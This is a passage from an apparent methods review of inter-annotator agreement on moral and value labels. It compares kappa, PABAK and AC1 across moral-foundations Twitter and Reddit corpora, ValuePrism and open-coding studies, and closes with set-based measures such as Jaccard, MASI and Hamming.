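Hoover and colleagues, like the Reddit team, asked annotators to aim for consistency without suppressing their own reading. They argue that no objective standard exists for checking a moral label. If trained people keep disagreeing, the link between the text and the foundation may be weak, and training them until they agree would only hide this. That is a good reason not to force agreement, although people also keep disagreeing when they misunderstand the guide. The Twitter annotators discussed difficult cases and, early on,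 sometimes changed their labels afterwards, which may have raised agreement somewhat.

### Kappa and PABAK by category

Hoover and colleagues report Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for how common a label is, and PABAK, which does not. The table gives the median across the seven topics. The paper's column for all topics combined repeats the Hurricane Sandy figures, so it is better to ignore that column.

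| Label | Median kappa | Lowest and highest kappa | Median PABAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 0.36 | 0.16, 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Harm | 0.35 | 0.18, 0.46 | 0.76 |
| Fairness | 0.33 | 0.03, 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Care | 0.32 | 0.10, 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Loyalty | 0.23 | 0.11, 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Purity | 0.20 | 0.10, 0.28 | 0.91 |
| Subversion | 0.19 | 0.05, 0.53 | 0.88 |
| Authority | 0.19 | −0.10, 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Degradation | 0.19 | 0.07, 0.28 | 0.88 |
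| Betrayal | 0.18 | 0.06, 0.36 | 0.88 |
| Non-moral | 0.32 | 0.02, 0.57 | 0.42 |

The two coefficients rank the labels in nearly opposite orders. Cheating has the highest kappa and the lowest PABAK of the ten moral labels, while purity has a low kappa and the highest PABAK. We would expect this if PABAK mainly reflected how rarely annotators used a label.

Hoover and colleagues attribute the low kappas to the rarity of moral content and conclude from PABAK that agreement is "reasonably high". Trager and colleagues present kappa and PABAK for the Reddit comments as heat maps. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*, which combines both corpora with a set of news sentences, calls the PABAK values for both "relatively medium". Cao and colleagues also report both coefficients and write that "greater consistency can be attained by addressing prevalence issues". But switching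 from kappa to PABAK does not make annotators more consistent, since the labels stay the same.

### What random ticking would score

Annotators who tick a rare label at random can get a high PABAK, as the example of Ana and Ben showed. If each of them ticks it on a proportion *p* of the texts, PABAK is (1 − 2*p*)², which is close to 1 when *p* is small.

In the Reddit corpus, purity is the majority label in only 323 of the 16,123 comments, or 2%. If two annotators each ticked purity at random on 2% of comments, they would agree on 96% of comments. Their PABAK would be 0.92 and their kappa 0, and they would both tick purity on only about six comments in the corpus. Individual annotators may have ticked purity more often than 2% of the time, since the majority didn't share some of their ticks. But even at 4%, random ticking would give a PABAK of 0.85.

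The Baltimore tweets are a similar case. For authority, PABAK is 0.85 and kappa is −0.01. These figures imply that annotators ticked authority a little under 4% of the time and agreed on it no more often than chance. Random ticking at that rate would have produced a majority for authority on about 25 of the 5,593 tweets, and the actual number was 17. The high PABAK is therefore not evidence that these annotators could recognise authority.

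The same calculation for purity shows how little of each PABAK value depends on recognising it:

| Topic | Reported PABAK | PABAK from random ticking at the same rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Lives Matter | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.20 |
| Baltimore protests | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Black Lives Matter | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| 2016 election | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Offensive language | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
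| #MeToo | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Hurricane Sandy | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.16 |

The kappas are above zero, so the annotators agreed more often than expected by chance. But when one annotator ticked purity, another agreed only about 11% to 31% of the time, depending on the topic. A high PABAK is therefore not evidence that annotators recognise rare values reliably.

Rarity does not explain all the low kappas either. In the election tweets, kappa and PABAK for "non-moral" are both 0.29. The two match when annotators use a label about half the time, so imbalance did not lower this kappa. The annotators often disagreed about whether a tweet had any moral content. In the All Lives Matter tweets, kappa for "non-moral" was only 0.02, although it was the majority label for 39% of the tweets. A rare label can also have a moderate kappa. Authority was the majority label for about 5% of the Black Lives Matter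 tweets, and its kappa there was 0.54.

Low agreement also affects the labels that most users of the corpus see. Hoover and colleagues treated a label as the majority's choice if at least half of a tweet's annotators gave it, so a two–two split counted as a yes. In the election tweets, most of which had four annotators, 61% of the majority labels from an even number of annotators were ties. A program trained on these majority labels learns many of them as settled, even though half the annotators did not see the value in the tweet.

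### A model of each annotator's habits

Some of the agreement figures suggest that individual annotators applied the same label at very different rates. For authority in the offensive-language tweets, kappa was −0.10, which is worse than chance. A similar value would result if one of three annotators ticked authority on about a third of the tweets and the other two almost never did.

*Learning Moral Diversity*, the 2026 reanalysis of the Twitter corpus, examined such habits directly. It first calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which can handle missing labels, because the average annotator had labelled only about a seventh of the tweets. Alpha was low to moderate for every foundation and noticeably lower for authority, loyalty and purity than for care and fairness.

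The study also mapped which annotators had worked on the same tweets, linking two people if they shared at least 500. The map split into separate clusters, and some groups of annotators had no tweets in common. This makes it hard to compare groups. If one group ticks loyalty more often than another, its members may be quicker to see loyalty, or they may have read tweets that contained more of it.

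The researchers then trained a program to predict what a particular annotator would answer. For each foundation, the answer could be virtue, vice or absent. They compared three versions:

- **No annotator information.** BERT, a language model from 2018, converts the tweet into a list of numbers, and a final step turns these into a score for each of the three answers. Every annotator gets the same prediction.
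- **Three numbers per annotator.** The program adds a personal adjustment to each score. For example, someone who often leaves care unmarked gets a higher score for "absent" on every tweet.
- **A full layer per annotator.** Each annotator has their own set of weights for turning the content of a tweet into scores. The program can learn that one person responds to certain kinds of content and another person does not.

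They measured success with the F1 score, which is high only if the program finds most of the cases of an answer and is usually right when it predicts that answer. Macro F1 gives equal weight to the scores for virtue, vice and absent, so a program can't do well by always predicting "absent". They put all of a tweet's labels in either the training data or the test data, so they always tested the program on new tweets, although the annotators who labelled those tweets had also labelled tweets in the training data.

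| Foundation | Share of answers marking virtue or vice | No annotator information | Three numbers each | Full layer each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 20.4% | 67.4 | 70.2 | 75.1 |
| Fairness | 19.2% | 69.7 | 71.1 | 74.9 |
| Authority | 14.4% | 57.3 | 64.6 | 71.3 |
| Loyalty | 13.6% | 62.1 | 64.3 | 70.0 |
| Purity | 9.3% | 56.3 | 62.7 | 72.9 |
| Average | | 62.6 | 66.8 | 72.8 |

The first version gives one answer per tweet, so whenever two annotators disagree, it must be wrong about at least one of them. Knowing who the annotator is raised the average from 62.6 to 72.8, so the disagreements were not all random slips.

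About four of those ten points came from the three numbers per annotator. When the researchers replaced these learned numbers with a simple measure of how often each person used each answer compared with everyone else, the program did about as well. They argue that the learned numbers contain extra information, because the two sets of values differ in size. But since that information did not improve the predictions, this part of the gain may only reflect that some people tick more boxes than others. We would expect such differences, because the guide told annotators to be somewhat conservative without specifying how much.

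The remaining six points are more interesting because the full layer can learn how a person responds to particular content. Those responses could reflect a moral outlook, as when a religious annotator sees purity in tweets that others read as neutral. They could also just reflect a personal labelling rule, such as counting every mention of prayer as purity.

An annotator's identity also gives information about which tweets they read. If someone labelled mostly offensive-language tweets, about 90% of which were non-moral by majority vote, the program could learn to predict "absent" for that person partly because of the topic. Topic is unlikely to explain everything, because the study also found differences within a cluster whose members had read similar tweets. Two of them tended to leave both care and fairness unmarked. Two others had similar habits for care but opposite ones for fairness,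 so a person is not simply strict or generous overall.

The study did not test whether annotators' habits carry over from one topic to another. The researchers did use the full-layer version to predict how all 23 annotators would label every tweet, then averaged the predictions. The averages matched the majority labels much less well than the version without annotator information did. The researchers thought this was because the program had to predict how annotators would label kinds of tweets they had never seen. If the habits were general moral outlooks, we might expect them to carry over better, though the program may just have had too little data to learn them.

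*Learning Moral Diversity* also reports that the full layer helped most with authority, loyalty and purity, and connects this to research in moral psychology in which people across the political spectrum endorse care and fairness but fewer endorse the other three. That explanation is plausible, but annotators also used those three labels least often, and the program had more room to improve on them.

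The annotators' own values also make the inconsistent labels harder to interpret. Ten of the 13 annotators Hoover and colleagues surveyed placed themselves on the liberal side of politics. On a moral questionnaire scored from 0 to 5, they averaged 3.67 for care and 3.55 for fairness, but 1.96 for authority, 1.86 for loyalty and 1.46 for purity. They may have labelled the last three inconsistently because they disagreed about those values, or because none of them found such concerns familiar. A group with more conservatives might have shown which explanation was right.

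Annotators' personal habits also matter when researchers use the corpora to compare AI models. In the 2026 version of their paper, Trager and colleagues found that two small general-purpose language models, Llama3-8B and Ministral-8B, did worse on the Reddit comments than BERT-style models trained on the corpus. They tested the general-purpose models with instructions alone, with a few examples, and with some additional training. A model given only instructions cannot learn the five student annotators' habits, so part of its shortfall may be unrelated to how well it recognises moral language.

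The annotators had filled in these questionnaires after the labelling, but the 2026 researchers did not have them, and age and gender may not be good substitutes. *That is Unacceptable* (2025), a study of "cancelling", the public withdrawal of support from someone over their conduct, gave its annotators a moral foundations questionnaire. It found no statistically significant relationship between their scores and their gender, age or role as stakeholders. Its annotators agreed moderately on stance (alpha 0.501) but much less on acceptability (alpha 0.222).

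## Judging which values, rights and duties bear on a situation: ValuePrism

For ValuePrism, a dataset from 2023, a language model proposed values for each situation and annotators judged whether the proposals fitted. They mostly answered "yes", unlike the students who labelled tweets and Reddit comments, who mostly answered "no". On relevance, any two ValuePrism annotators agreed about 90% of the time, yet kappa was close to zero.

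*Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) introduces ValuePrism, a dataset built from 31,000 short situations, such as "Giving your friend a dog for his birthday", that members of the public had typed into Delphi, a research demo that gave moral verdicts. For each situation, GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, listed relevant values (goods or ideals that people pursue), rights (claims against others) and duties (obligations to others). It explained each item in one to three sentences and marked whether the item supports the act, opposes it or could do either depending on context. An average situation has about three values, two duties and one or two rights, and the dataset has 218,000 items in total.

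ValuePrism has no fixed list of labels. GPT-4 used about 4,200 values, 4,600 rights and 12,800 duties, which a 2026 project has since mapped to Schwartz's values. The researchers used a model because people find it hard to think of everything that might matter. They write that their own lists were more accurate, but GPT-4's were often broader. Generating the dataset cost only $1,043.80, while paying people to check a tenth of it cost $4,680.

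### Opposing marks on one situation

One of the situations is driving 50 mph over the speed limit to get one's wife to a hospital. GPT-4 listed eight items:

| | Supports speeding | Opposes speeding |
|---|---|---|
| Values | well-being | safety; respect for the law |
| Rights | the wife's right to healthcare | other people's right to safety |
| Duties | to protect one's family | to obey the law; to drive responsibly |

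The marks show that the wife's medical need is a reason to speed, while the law and the danger to other people are reasons not to. Without the marks, the reader would have to work out whether "safety" counted for or against speeding, since speeding might also make the wife safer.

The marks don't show how sharp the conflict is, which depends on how ill she is and whether an ambulance could reach her sooner. They also don't show which side should prevail. Five items oppose speeding and three support it, but three of the opposing items describe much the same danger to other people.

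This overlap matters if someone adds up the marks. Sorensen and colleagues trained a model called Kaleido on ValuePrism, and one version reaches verdicts by summing the marks, weighted by the model's relevance rating for each item. This version removes near-duplicates only within each type, so a concern about safety can count three times, as a value, a right and a duty. Still, its verdicts were more uncertain for scenarios labelled highly ambiguous in another dataset than for clear-cut ones, so opposing marks do seem to carry some information about which cases people find difficult.

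Individual marks can be doubtful. *Labels have Human Values* (2026), which uses ValuePrism, includes a sample entry that marks "right to life" as "support" for putting an injured animal out of its misery, where many readers would expect "oppose".

### What the annotators checked

Sorensen and colleagues first had three crowd workers check each item for about 3,000 situations. The workers judged whether the item was good (relevant, sensible and reasonable) and whether its mark was correct. All three approved 91% of the items and 87% of the marks, but Fleiss's kappa was only 0.04 for the items and 0.12 for the marks. The researchers attribute the low kappas to skewed answers (the prevalence paradox) and call the absolute agreement "quite high".

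However, the workers would have reached 91% even if their answers were unrelated. Individual workers said "good" 97% of the time, so all three would say it by chance for 0.97³, or 91%, of items. The same calculation for the marks gives 0.95³, or 86%, close to the reported 87%. The workers approved of nearly everything, but when one objected to an item, the others rarely objected to the same one.

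A second check covered 698 items from 100 situations that Kaleido had not seen in training. GPT-4 and five sizes of Kaleido each supplied explanations and marks for these items. For each system, three annotators judged whether the item was relevant, whether the explanation was good and whether the mark was correct. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025) reproduces the form, which confirms that all three questions were yes-or-no. The instructions told annotators not to worry if they found few bad examples, which may have encouraged them to say yes.

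### Working backwards from kappa

The paper gives pairwise agreement and kappa for each question, and these two figures are enough to recover how often people said yes. For relevance, agreement was 0.903 and kappa was 0.073. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the chance agreement:

chance agreement = (0.903 − 0.073) / (1 − 0.073) ≈ 0.895

If *p* is the pooled proportion of "yes" answers, chance agreement is *p*² + (1 − *p*)². This equals 0.895 when *p* is about 0.945, so about 94.5% of the answers were the same. The result would be identical if those answers were "no", but given the high approval in the earlier check, they were almost certainly "yes".

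| Question | Pairwise agreement | Fleiss's kappa | Implied chance agreement | Implied share of yes | Implied AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the item relevant? | 0.903 | 0.073 | 0.895 | 94.5% | 0.89 |
| Is the explanation good? | 0.842 | 0.180 | 0.807 | 89.2% | 0.80 |
| Is the mark correct? | 0.860 | 0.345 | 0.786 | 87.8% | 0.82 |

We can test this method on the last two questions because the paper reports how often annotators approved each system's explanations and marks. The approval rates average 89.2% and 87.8% over the six systems, exactly as the calculation implies.

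Relevance has the lowest kappa of the three questions but the highest AC1, so the two coefficients rank the questions differently, as kappa and PABAK gave different rankings for the tweets.

### Relevant items or undiscerning annotators

On a generous reading, nearly every item was relevant and the annotators could see it. GPT-4 had been asked for relevant values, so we would expect most of them to be relevant. The 94.5% rate of yes answers would then be correct, and kappa would be low only because there was so little to disagree about.

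The other reading is that the data provide almost no evidence about whether these annotators can tell a relevant value from an irrelevant one. Someone who clicked "yes" every time without reading would have matched the others on 94.5% of comparisons, more often than the real annotators matched each other. When one annotator called an item irrelevant, a second agreed only about 12% of the time. Out of 698 items, three annotators would have split on about 100 and unanimously rejected at most five.

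*Agreement and Information in the Reliability of Coding* (2011) treats this as a problem of missing information. When labels hardly vary, they provide little evidence about the reliability of the process that produced them, much as a small experiment has little power to detect an effect. The paper proposes measures of that information to report alongside Krippendorff's alpha. On this account, neither 0.073 nor an AC1 of 0.89 proves whether the annotators were good judges of relevance.

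The annotators' objections were at least partly systematic. Each item received 18 relevance answers across the six systems, and the share of yes answers correlated with Kaleido's relevance scores at 0.25 to 0.31. Averaging also makes the answers more reliable. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a kappa of 0.073 between single annotators corresponds to a reliability of roughly 0.59 for the average of 18, provided the answers came from different people.

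A separate experiment is less encouraging. Two annotators at a time compared a list of values, rights and duties from GPT-4 with a list from another system, for 200 situations. One question was which list made fewer mistakes or had a higher share of relevant items. The annotators agreed 45.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.052. Skewed answers can't explain this low kappa, because the implied chance agreement is only 43%. (The paper also reports an alpha of 0.257 without stating how it measured distance, so agreement may have been somewhat better than kappa suggests.)

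The annotators also seem to have rewarded length. When Sorensen and colleagues adjusted Kaleido to list about five, eight and eleven items, its win rate against GPT-4 on accuracy rose from 32.4% to 58.9% to 69.0%. Longer lists should be more complete, but there is no obvious reason for them to contain a smaller share of mistakes. Annotators did notice relevance to some extent. For lists of about eleven items, the win rate fell from 69.0% to 64.3% when the researchers switched off Kaleido's relevance filter.

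### Adding irrelevant values

To find out whether the annotators could recognise irrelevant values, the researchers needed to show them some. Suppose they had mixed the 698 items with 698 irrelevant ones, and that pairs of annotators agreed on 90.3% of the added items as well. Overall agreement would be the same whether annotators spotted the irrelevant items or waved them through:

| Annotators' answers on the added items | Observed agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
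|---|---|---|---|
| 94.5% "relevant" | 0.903 | 0.07 | 0.89 |
| 94.5% "irrelevant" | 0.903 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Kappa would separate the two outcomes clearly. AC1 would actually be higher if the annotators failed.

The marks may show this effect in real data. When workers checked only GPT-4's marks, they approved 95% of them and kappa was 0.12. In the second check, some marks came from weaker models, the smallest of which was right only 72.3% of the time, and kappa was 0.345. The items and instructions also differed, so the wrong marks may not account for the whole increase. Annotators can agree about mistakes only if there are some to find, and there were few on relevance because all six systems worked from the same list of GPT-4's proposals.

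The researchers could easily have obtained irrelevant values, since they had already made thousands of them to train Kaleido. They took values that GPT-4 had written for one situation and randomly attached them to another. The results include "punctuality" for making a dinner that nobody else likes, and "duty to uphold human rights" for talking about a miscarriage. Someone would have to remove the pairs that happen to fit, because a general value such as well-being bears on almost anything.

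Such random pairs would mostly catch annotators who weren't reading. A harder test would use far-fetched connections, such as "care for the environment" as a reason not to speed to the hospital, because fast driving burns more fuel. These items have no established right answers, but they would show whether annotators agree on how remote a connection can be and still count. It would also be better to report the share of yes answers separately for the original, random and far-fetched items, since any overall kappa would depend on how many of each the researchers included.

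### Whether different groups agreed with the values

In a further study, Sorensen and colleagues recruited 613 people in the United States through a survey company and tried to include marginalised groups. The participants read 683 items about 100 situations and said whether they personally agreed with each item and whether any perspective was missing.

On average, people agreed with 81% of the items and reported a missing perspective 30% of the time. In the earlier check, crowd workers suggested missing items only 0.35% of the time. Much of the gap is probably because the survey asked everyone directly, whereas the earlier form offered a box to tick and fill in. The 30% is hard to interpret because many people wrote only "Yes" or something that did not fit the format of values, rights and duties. Still, the 0.35% is weak evidence that GPT-4's lists were complete.

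The researchers reported no agreement coefficient for the survey because they were asking for opinions. A coefficient would have been useful, because the answers varied much more than in the other checks and people often rejected the same items. Only 8% agreed that tenants might have a duty of gratitude to tip their landlord, and 24% agreed that killing a potato to save a frog could show a lack of respect for nature. With roughly 45 answers per item, these low figures are unlikely to be due to chance. People can evidently recognise a weak claim when asked for their own view. It is less clear whether they would also call it irrelevant, because the crowd workers in the first check had instructions to accept anything that someone else might reasonably think.

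Sorensen and colleagues compared groups by age, gender, race, politics, sexual orientation, religion, religiosity and education, and found no statistically significant differences after correcting for running 32 tests. Before the correction, men were more likely than others to report a missing perspective, and heterosexual people were less likely to. Bisexual participants reported one 56.5% of the time, compared with 29.1% for heterosexual participants, but only 35 participants were bisexual. Some groups, such as the three Hindus and two Muslims, were far too small to support any conclusion.

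The tests also compared each group's average agreement across all items, which can hide differences over particular values because differences in opposite directions largely cancel out. Conservatives agreed with 80.0% of items and liberals with 82.6%. But 16 of 17 liberals and only 7 of 17 conservatives agreed that a duty to protect life was a reason to shelter a fugitive in Pennsylvania in 1851. On giving people things for free, 8 of 9 conservatives and 4 of 16 liberals accepted the objection that people should earn what they receive. The researchers picked these examples because the gaps were large, and among 683 items a few such gaps would appear by chance. Testing whether liberals and conservatives accept different values would take many more answers per item.

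## Building the list of categories from the texts themselves

The students who labelled tweets and the crowd workers who checked ValuePrism both worked with categories that someone else had supplied. Researchers can instead have annotators make up categories as they read the texts, a method that social scientists call open coding. An annotator who thinks the sick-day lie is dishonest can then write "honesty" without checking whether a theory includes it. But the annotators then have to define the categories and apply them at the same time.

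### Six readers without a list

Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas*, tried building categories from posts on r/AmItheAsshole. Six of them each read 20 random posts from a sample of 60 and wrote whatever short labels seemed to fit. Trager and colleagues' students had seen only comments from that forum.

They had expected each post to fall into a single category, such as money or relationships, but most posts received several labels of different kinds. Some labels named the people involved (roommates), while others named the occasion (a wedding) or what had gone wrong (dishonesty). Some readers gave a few broad labels, and others gave many detailed ones. Agreement was around 30%.

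Nguyen and colleagues don't explain what counted as a match, so the 30% is only a rough figure. It is also better than it looks, because two people inventing their own labels will seldom write the same word by chance.

One reader also tried to add categories that the sample lacked, such as gyms, shops, restaurants and churches, because "school" was already on the list. The researchers could not tell from sixty posts how many such categories the forum needed. Sorting the posts consistently required a vocabulary that they could only find by sorting posts.

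### From word clusters to 47 topics

They then used topic modelling, in which a program groups texts by the words they share. Their program counted the words in 102,998 posts, ignoring word order, and looked for clusters of words that tend to occur together. The typical words of one cluster included "car", "drive", "gas" and "uber". A post can belong to several clusters, so a quarrel over petrol money can belong partly to driving and partly to money. About 40 clusters gave the best fit on a statistical measure, but some of those were so large and vague that the researchers chose 70.

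Three authors independently named each cluster in a word or two, after looking at its ten most typical words and six of its posts. Two reviewers from the team then compared the names.

| Reviewers' decision | Clusters | Example of the three answers |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 17 | pets, pets, pets |
| Close in meaning | 41 | celebration, gifts, celebrations |
| Settled by discussion | 9 | appearance, tattoos, appearance |
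| No agreement | 3 | entertain, relationships, army |

The three authors agreed on the exact wording for 24% of the clusters, or 83% if we include answers that the reviewers judged close in meaning. The reviewers were sometimes generous, as when they counted a gift and a celebration as close. All three authors had named one cluster "family", but the reviewers renamed it "death" because most of its posts were about relatives who had died. After merging clusters with the same name, they had 47 topics covering 93.5% of the posts.

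Next, 285 people recruited online tested the names. In the main version of the survey, they saw a post with the program's four most probable topics and ticked any that fitted, or none. On 450 new posts, 59.2% of answers included the program's first choice, and 81.9% included its first or second. These figures measure how well people agreed with the program, not with one another. People ticked 1.75 of the four topics on average. Ticking that many at random would have included the first choice about 44% of the time and at least one of the top two roughly 70%.

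Another version of the survey, which kept the top two topics and replaced the other two with random ones, gives stronger evidence. People ticked the top two 68.0% and 58.4% of the time, and each random topic only about 8% of the time. The ValuePrism checks did not include irrelevant items like these.

### Topics are not values

One post in the survey asks whether it would be wrong to add a few lies to a graduate school application. The program's four topics for it were education, school, money and mental health. Most people would say that the post is about honesty, which is not among the 47 topics. The program would probably label the sick-day request "work" and "friends". The naming process even removed some moral content, because the reviewers chose "race" over "racism", the term that names a wrong rather than only a subject.

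A post's topic also doesn't determine which values conflict in it. A post about a wedding might set loyalty to a sister against fairness to a brother, or honesty about the dress against kindness.

People agree on topics much more readily than on values. In *Taking a SEAT* (Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues, 2025), five annotators labelled the same 50 comments by Dutch residents on local energy policy. Fleiss's kappa was 0.514 for the topic and 0.014 for the values. Part of the gap may come from the answer format, because annotators could mark several values per comment and Fleiss's kappa assumes one answer. They chose from a list of 54 values, which the researchers later grouped into 20. Kappa was also close to zero for emotions, where annotators could again choose more than one. Still, the reliability of the value labels can't be inferred from the agreement on topics.

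Open coding can produce moral categories if the readers look for them. *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* (Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues, 2025) catalogues what people on the same forum worry they have done wrong. Three of the authors read about 400 posts together, coded another 100 separately and settled their disagreements through discussion. They ended up with 29 types of dilemma, such as breaking a promise or revealing a secret. In the sick-day request, telling the lie would be "misrepresentation". Refusing would be "relational omission", which means not doing what someone wants or expects of you in a relationship. Unlike "work" and "friends", these labels show what counts against each option.

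When 1,227 people applied the 29 types to 5,090 posts, at least two people chose the same type on 88.2% of posts. This is a lenient test, because if three people each picked three types at random, at least two of them would share a type on about 66% of posts.

### Disagreement about detail

Pistilli, Leidinger and colleagues (2024), in *CIVICS*, went about open coding more formally. CIVICS is a collection of 699 statements in five languages on immigration, disability rights, LGBTQI rights, social welfare and surrogacy, mostly from governments, news agencies and civil rights groups. Five of the authors labelled them in six stages:

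1. Each annotator proposed values for 50 random statements.
2. The group agreed on a common list.
3. They labelled separately, with three people per statement, and flagged about 15% of the statements for discussion.
4. They met to work through the hard cases, agreed on definitions and added labels that the list lacked, such as "anti-violence" and "right to housing".
5. Each annotator revised their own labels.
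6. They discussed the 156 statements on which they still differed.

At the meeting, they found that some annotators had used a label only if matching keywords appeared in the statement, while others had added every label that could be relevant. For example, one statement called for international initiatives against new "LGBTphobic" laws. All three annotators labelled it "anti-discrimination", and one also added "sexuality equality" and "gender inclusivity".

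All three annotators chose "anti-discrimination", and the extra labels mostly specify who should be free from discrimination. The third annotator differs from the other two in detail, though they count as disagreeing if only identical sets match. Annotators would disagree about substance if, for a statement about limiting asylum, one wrote only "national security" and another only "equity", because they would have different ideas of what the statement defends. The group adopted an instruction to include every relevant label, which can remove disagreements about detail but would do much less to remove disagreements about substance.

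It isn't always clear from the labels alone why annotators disagreed. An annotator who left out "gender inclusivity" may have thought it was too obvious to mention or irrelevant to the statement. The meeting helped because annotators could explain their choices. It also showed a third cause of disagreement, that they had understood "support" and "accessibility" differently in statements about disability.

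Broad labels can also hide disagreement about what a value means. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed 1,500 people's descriptions of how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but some people meant claims with sources, others meant expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views. Annotators who labelled all of these "truthfulness" would agree perfectly, but their labels would not record these differences.

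### Open lists and theory-based lists

The main argument for an open list is that it can cover values a fixed list misses. Yudkin and colleagues found that several of their types, including misrepresentation and revealing a secret, had almost no correlation with any moral foundation. This result somewhat overstates the gap, because they detected the foundations by counting words from a dictionary. Nguyen and colleagues used a similar dictionary and found no moral words in 43% of the forum's winning verdicts. Still, the foundations lack honesty, which comes up all the time on this forum.

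An open list can also fit the material better. In *What values should an agent align with?* (Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, 2022), two groups of three researchers built lists of values from Dutch residents' opinions on Covid-19 rules and energy policy. Each researcher drew up a list alone, then the group merged its three lists. For energy, one group's list included "landscape preservation" and "energy independence", which are much closer to what residents were arguing about than Schwartz's "security" or "universalism". Crowd workers used the new lists more often than Schwartz's ten values and agreed with each other more when using them.

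However, open lists are hard to compare, even when people build them from the same texts. The two Covid-19 lists had only one name in common, "autonomy". Some others clearly correspond, such as "enjoyment" and "pleasure", and Liscio and colleagues conclude that the method gives consistent results whoever applies it. But one list had "feasibility" and "control" where the other had "conformity" and "acceptance of misbehavior", so only one of them could be used to count how often people appealed to conformity.

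CIVICS has the same problem within a single project. Its labels include "equality" for disability, "equity" for immigration and "sexuality equality" for LGBTQI rights, so it is hard to count how often equality comes up overall. For a while, the annotators also kept refining the definitions as they thought of new nuances.

A theory-based list comes with definitions that other projects can reuse. For *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), twelve annotators working independently used definitions of Schwartz's ten values to choose one main value for each of 1,000 short Russian texts. Pairs of annotators matched on 62.4% of the texts, with a kappa of 0.582. Agreement was much higher than among the Reddit readers, but the task was easier because two language models had already agreed on a main value for every text, and the annotators could not answer that the real issue lay outside the ten values.

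Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale drew on both the texts and an existing theory. One of them open-coded 400 answers to learn what people were asking for. They then adopted a list derived from Schwartz's theory, added two categories and changed three. Two annotators using this list had an average kappa of 0.49. The changed categories, unlike the added ones, made the results harder to compare with other studies. "Social order" now covered safety restrictions on AI, so its frequency is not comparable with that of social order in another study. For moral dilemmas, it would probably be best to keep the theory's definitions and add categories for whatever is missing, starting with honesty.

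### Agreement before and after discussion

After the last discussion of the CIVICS statements, all three annotators had identical sets of labels for 638 of the 699. Pistilli and colleagues report this as 93.72%, but 638 of 699 is 91.3%. Neither figure is comparable with the Reddit readers' 30%, because those readers worked alone. The CIVICS annotators matched on 543 statements (78%) before the last discussion, but by then they had already met and revised their labels. Pistilli and colleagues give no matching rate for the third stage, when the annotators were still labelling separately.

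Discussion can raise a coefficient without making the instructions clearer. Ana and Ben disagreed about loyalty in 8 of 100 dilemmas and had a kappa of 0.46. Suppose they discuss those eight and agree on six, labelling three "yes" and three "no". They now match on 98 dilemmas, and kappa rises to 0.86. But a third annotator who had not heard the conversation would probably agree with them no better than they first agreed with each other.

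The higher kappa doesn't show why Ana and Ben agreed more. Ana may have pointed out something that Ben had missed, in which case the labels may well have improved, or Ben may have given in because Ana was more senior or more stubborn.

Researchers can avoid the confusion by reporting agreement both before and after annotators discuss their ratings. In Liscio and colleagues' study, two policy experts rated how useful each value would be for making policy. Their intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement for ratings, was 0.68. After they discussed their differences and rated everything again separately, it was 0.74, so the discussion had improved agreement only a little.

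Using new texts after the discussion is better still, since people remember what they said about the old ones. For example, in *A Study on Thinking Patterns of Large Reasoning Models in Code Generation* (2025), a software research paper, two annotators developed categories through discussion, then separately labelled 425 texts they had not used to build the list, with a kappa of 0.71. Annotators who had not helped develop the categories would have provided a stricter test.

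Some researchers choose not to calculate an agreement coefficient. *AI-Mediated Code Comment Improvement* (2025) cites arguments against using kappa in similar work and relies on discussion to resolve disagreements. This is reasonable while researchers are still looking for categories, because there is not yet a fixed task to repeat. Once they publish the list for others to use, those users need to know whether it works without its creators' help.

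## Measuring agreement when each annotator names several values

Three annotators read the sick-day request and may choose any number of values from a list of ten:

- **A:** loyalty, honesty
- **B:** honesty, fairness
- **C:** loyalty, honesty, care

No two answers are identical, so the annotators never agree if only exact matches count. They always agree if one shared value is enough, because all three named honesty. Neither rule is much use, because neither measures how much the answers overlap. A list of ten values allows 1,023 different non-empty answers, and treating each as a separate category would make A and C disagree completely when they differ only over care. Three common measures give partial credit for overlap.

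### Jaccard, MASI and Hamming

Jaccard similarity is the number of values that both annotators chose, divided by the number that at least one of them chose. A and B both chose honesty, and together they chose three different values, so their similarity is 1/3.

*Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation* (Passonneau, 2006) introduced a stricter measure. MASI multiplies the Jaccard similarity by 1 if the sets are identical, by 2/3 if one contains the other, and by 1/3 if they overlap but neither contains the other. If the sets have nothing in common, MASI is 0. C's answer contains A's, so they score 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, while A and B score 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9.

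Hamming agreement is the share of values on the list to which two annotators gave the same answer, yes or no. A and B differ on loyalty and fairness and match on the other eight values, so their agreement is 0.8.

| Annotators | Jaccard | MASI | Hamming, 10 values | Hamming, 54 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1/3 | 1/9 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| A and C | 2/3 | 4/9 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| B and C | 1/4 | 1/12 | 0.70 | 0.94 |

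The last column uses a list as long as the one for the Dutch energy comments. A and B haven't changed their choices, but their score rises to 0.96 because both leave another 44 values unticked. Menzner and Leidner compare this to the drawing that looks like either a rabbit or a duck. People disagree about which it is but agree that it isn't a horse, and adding more animals to the list raises their Hamming agreement without settling the disagreement.

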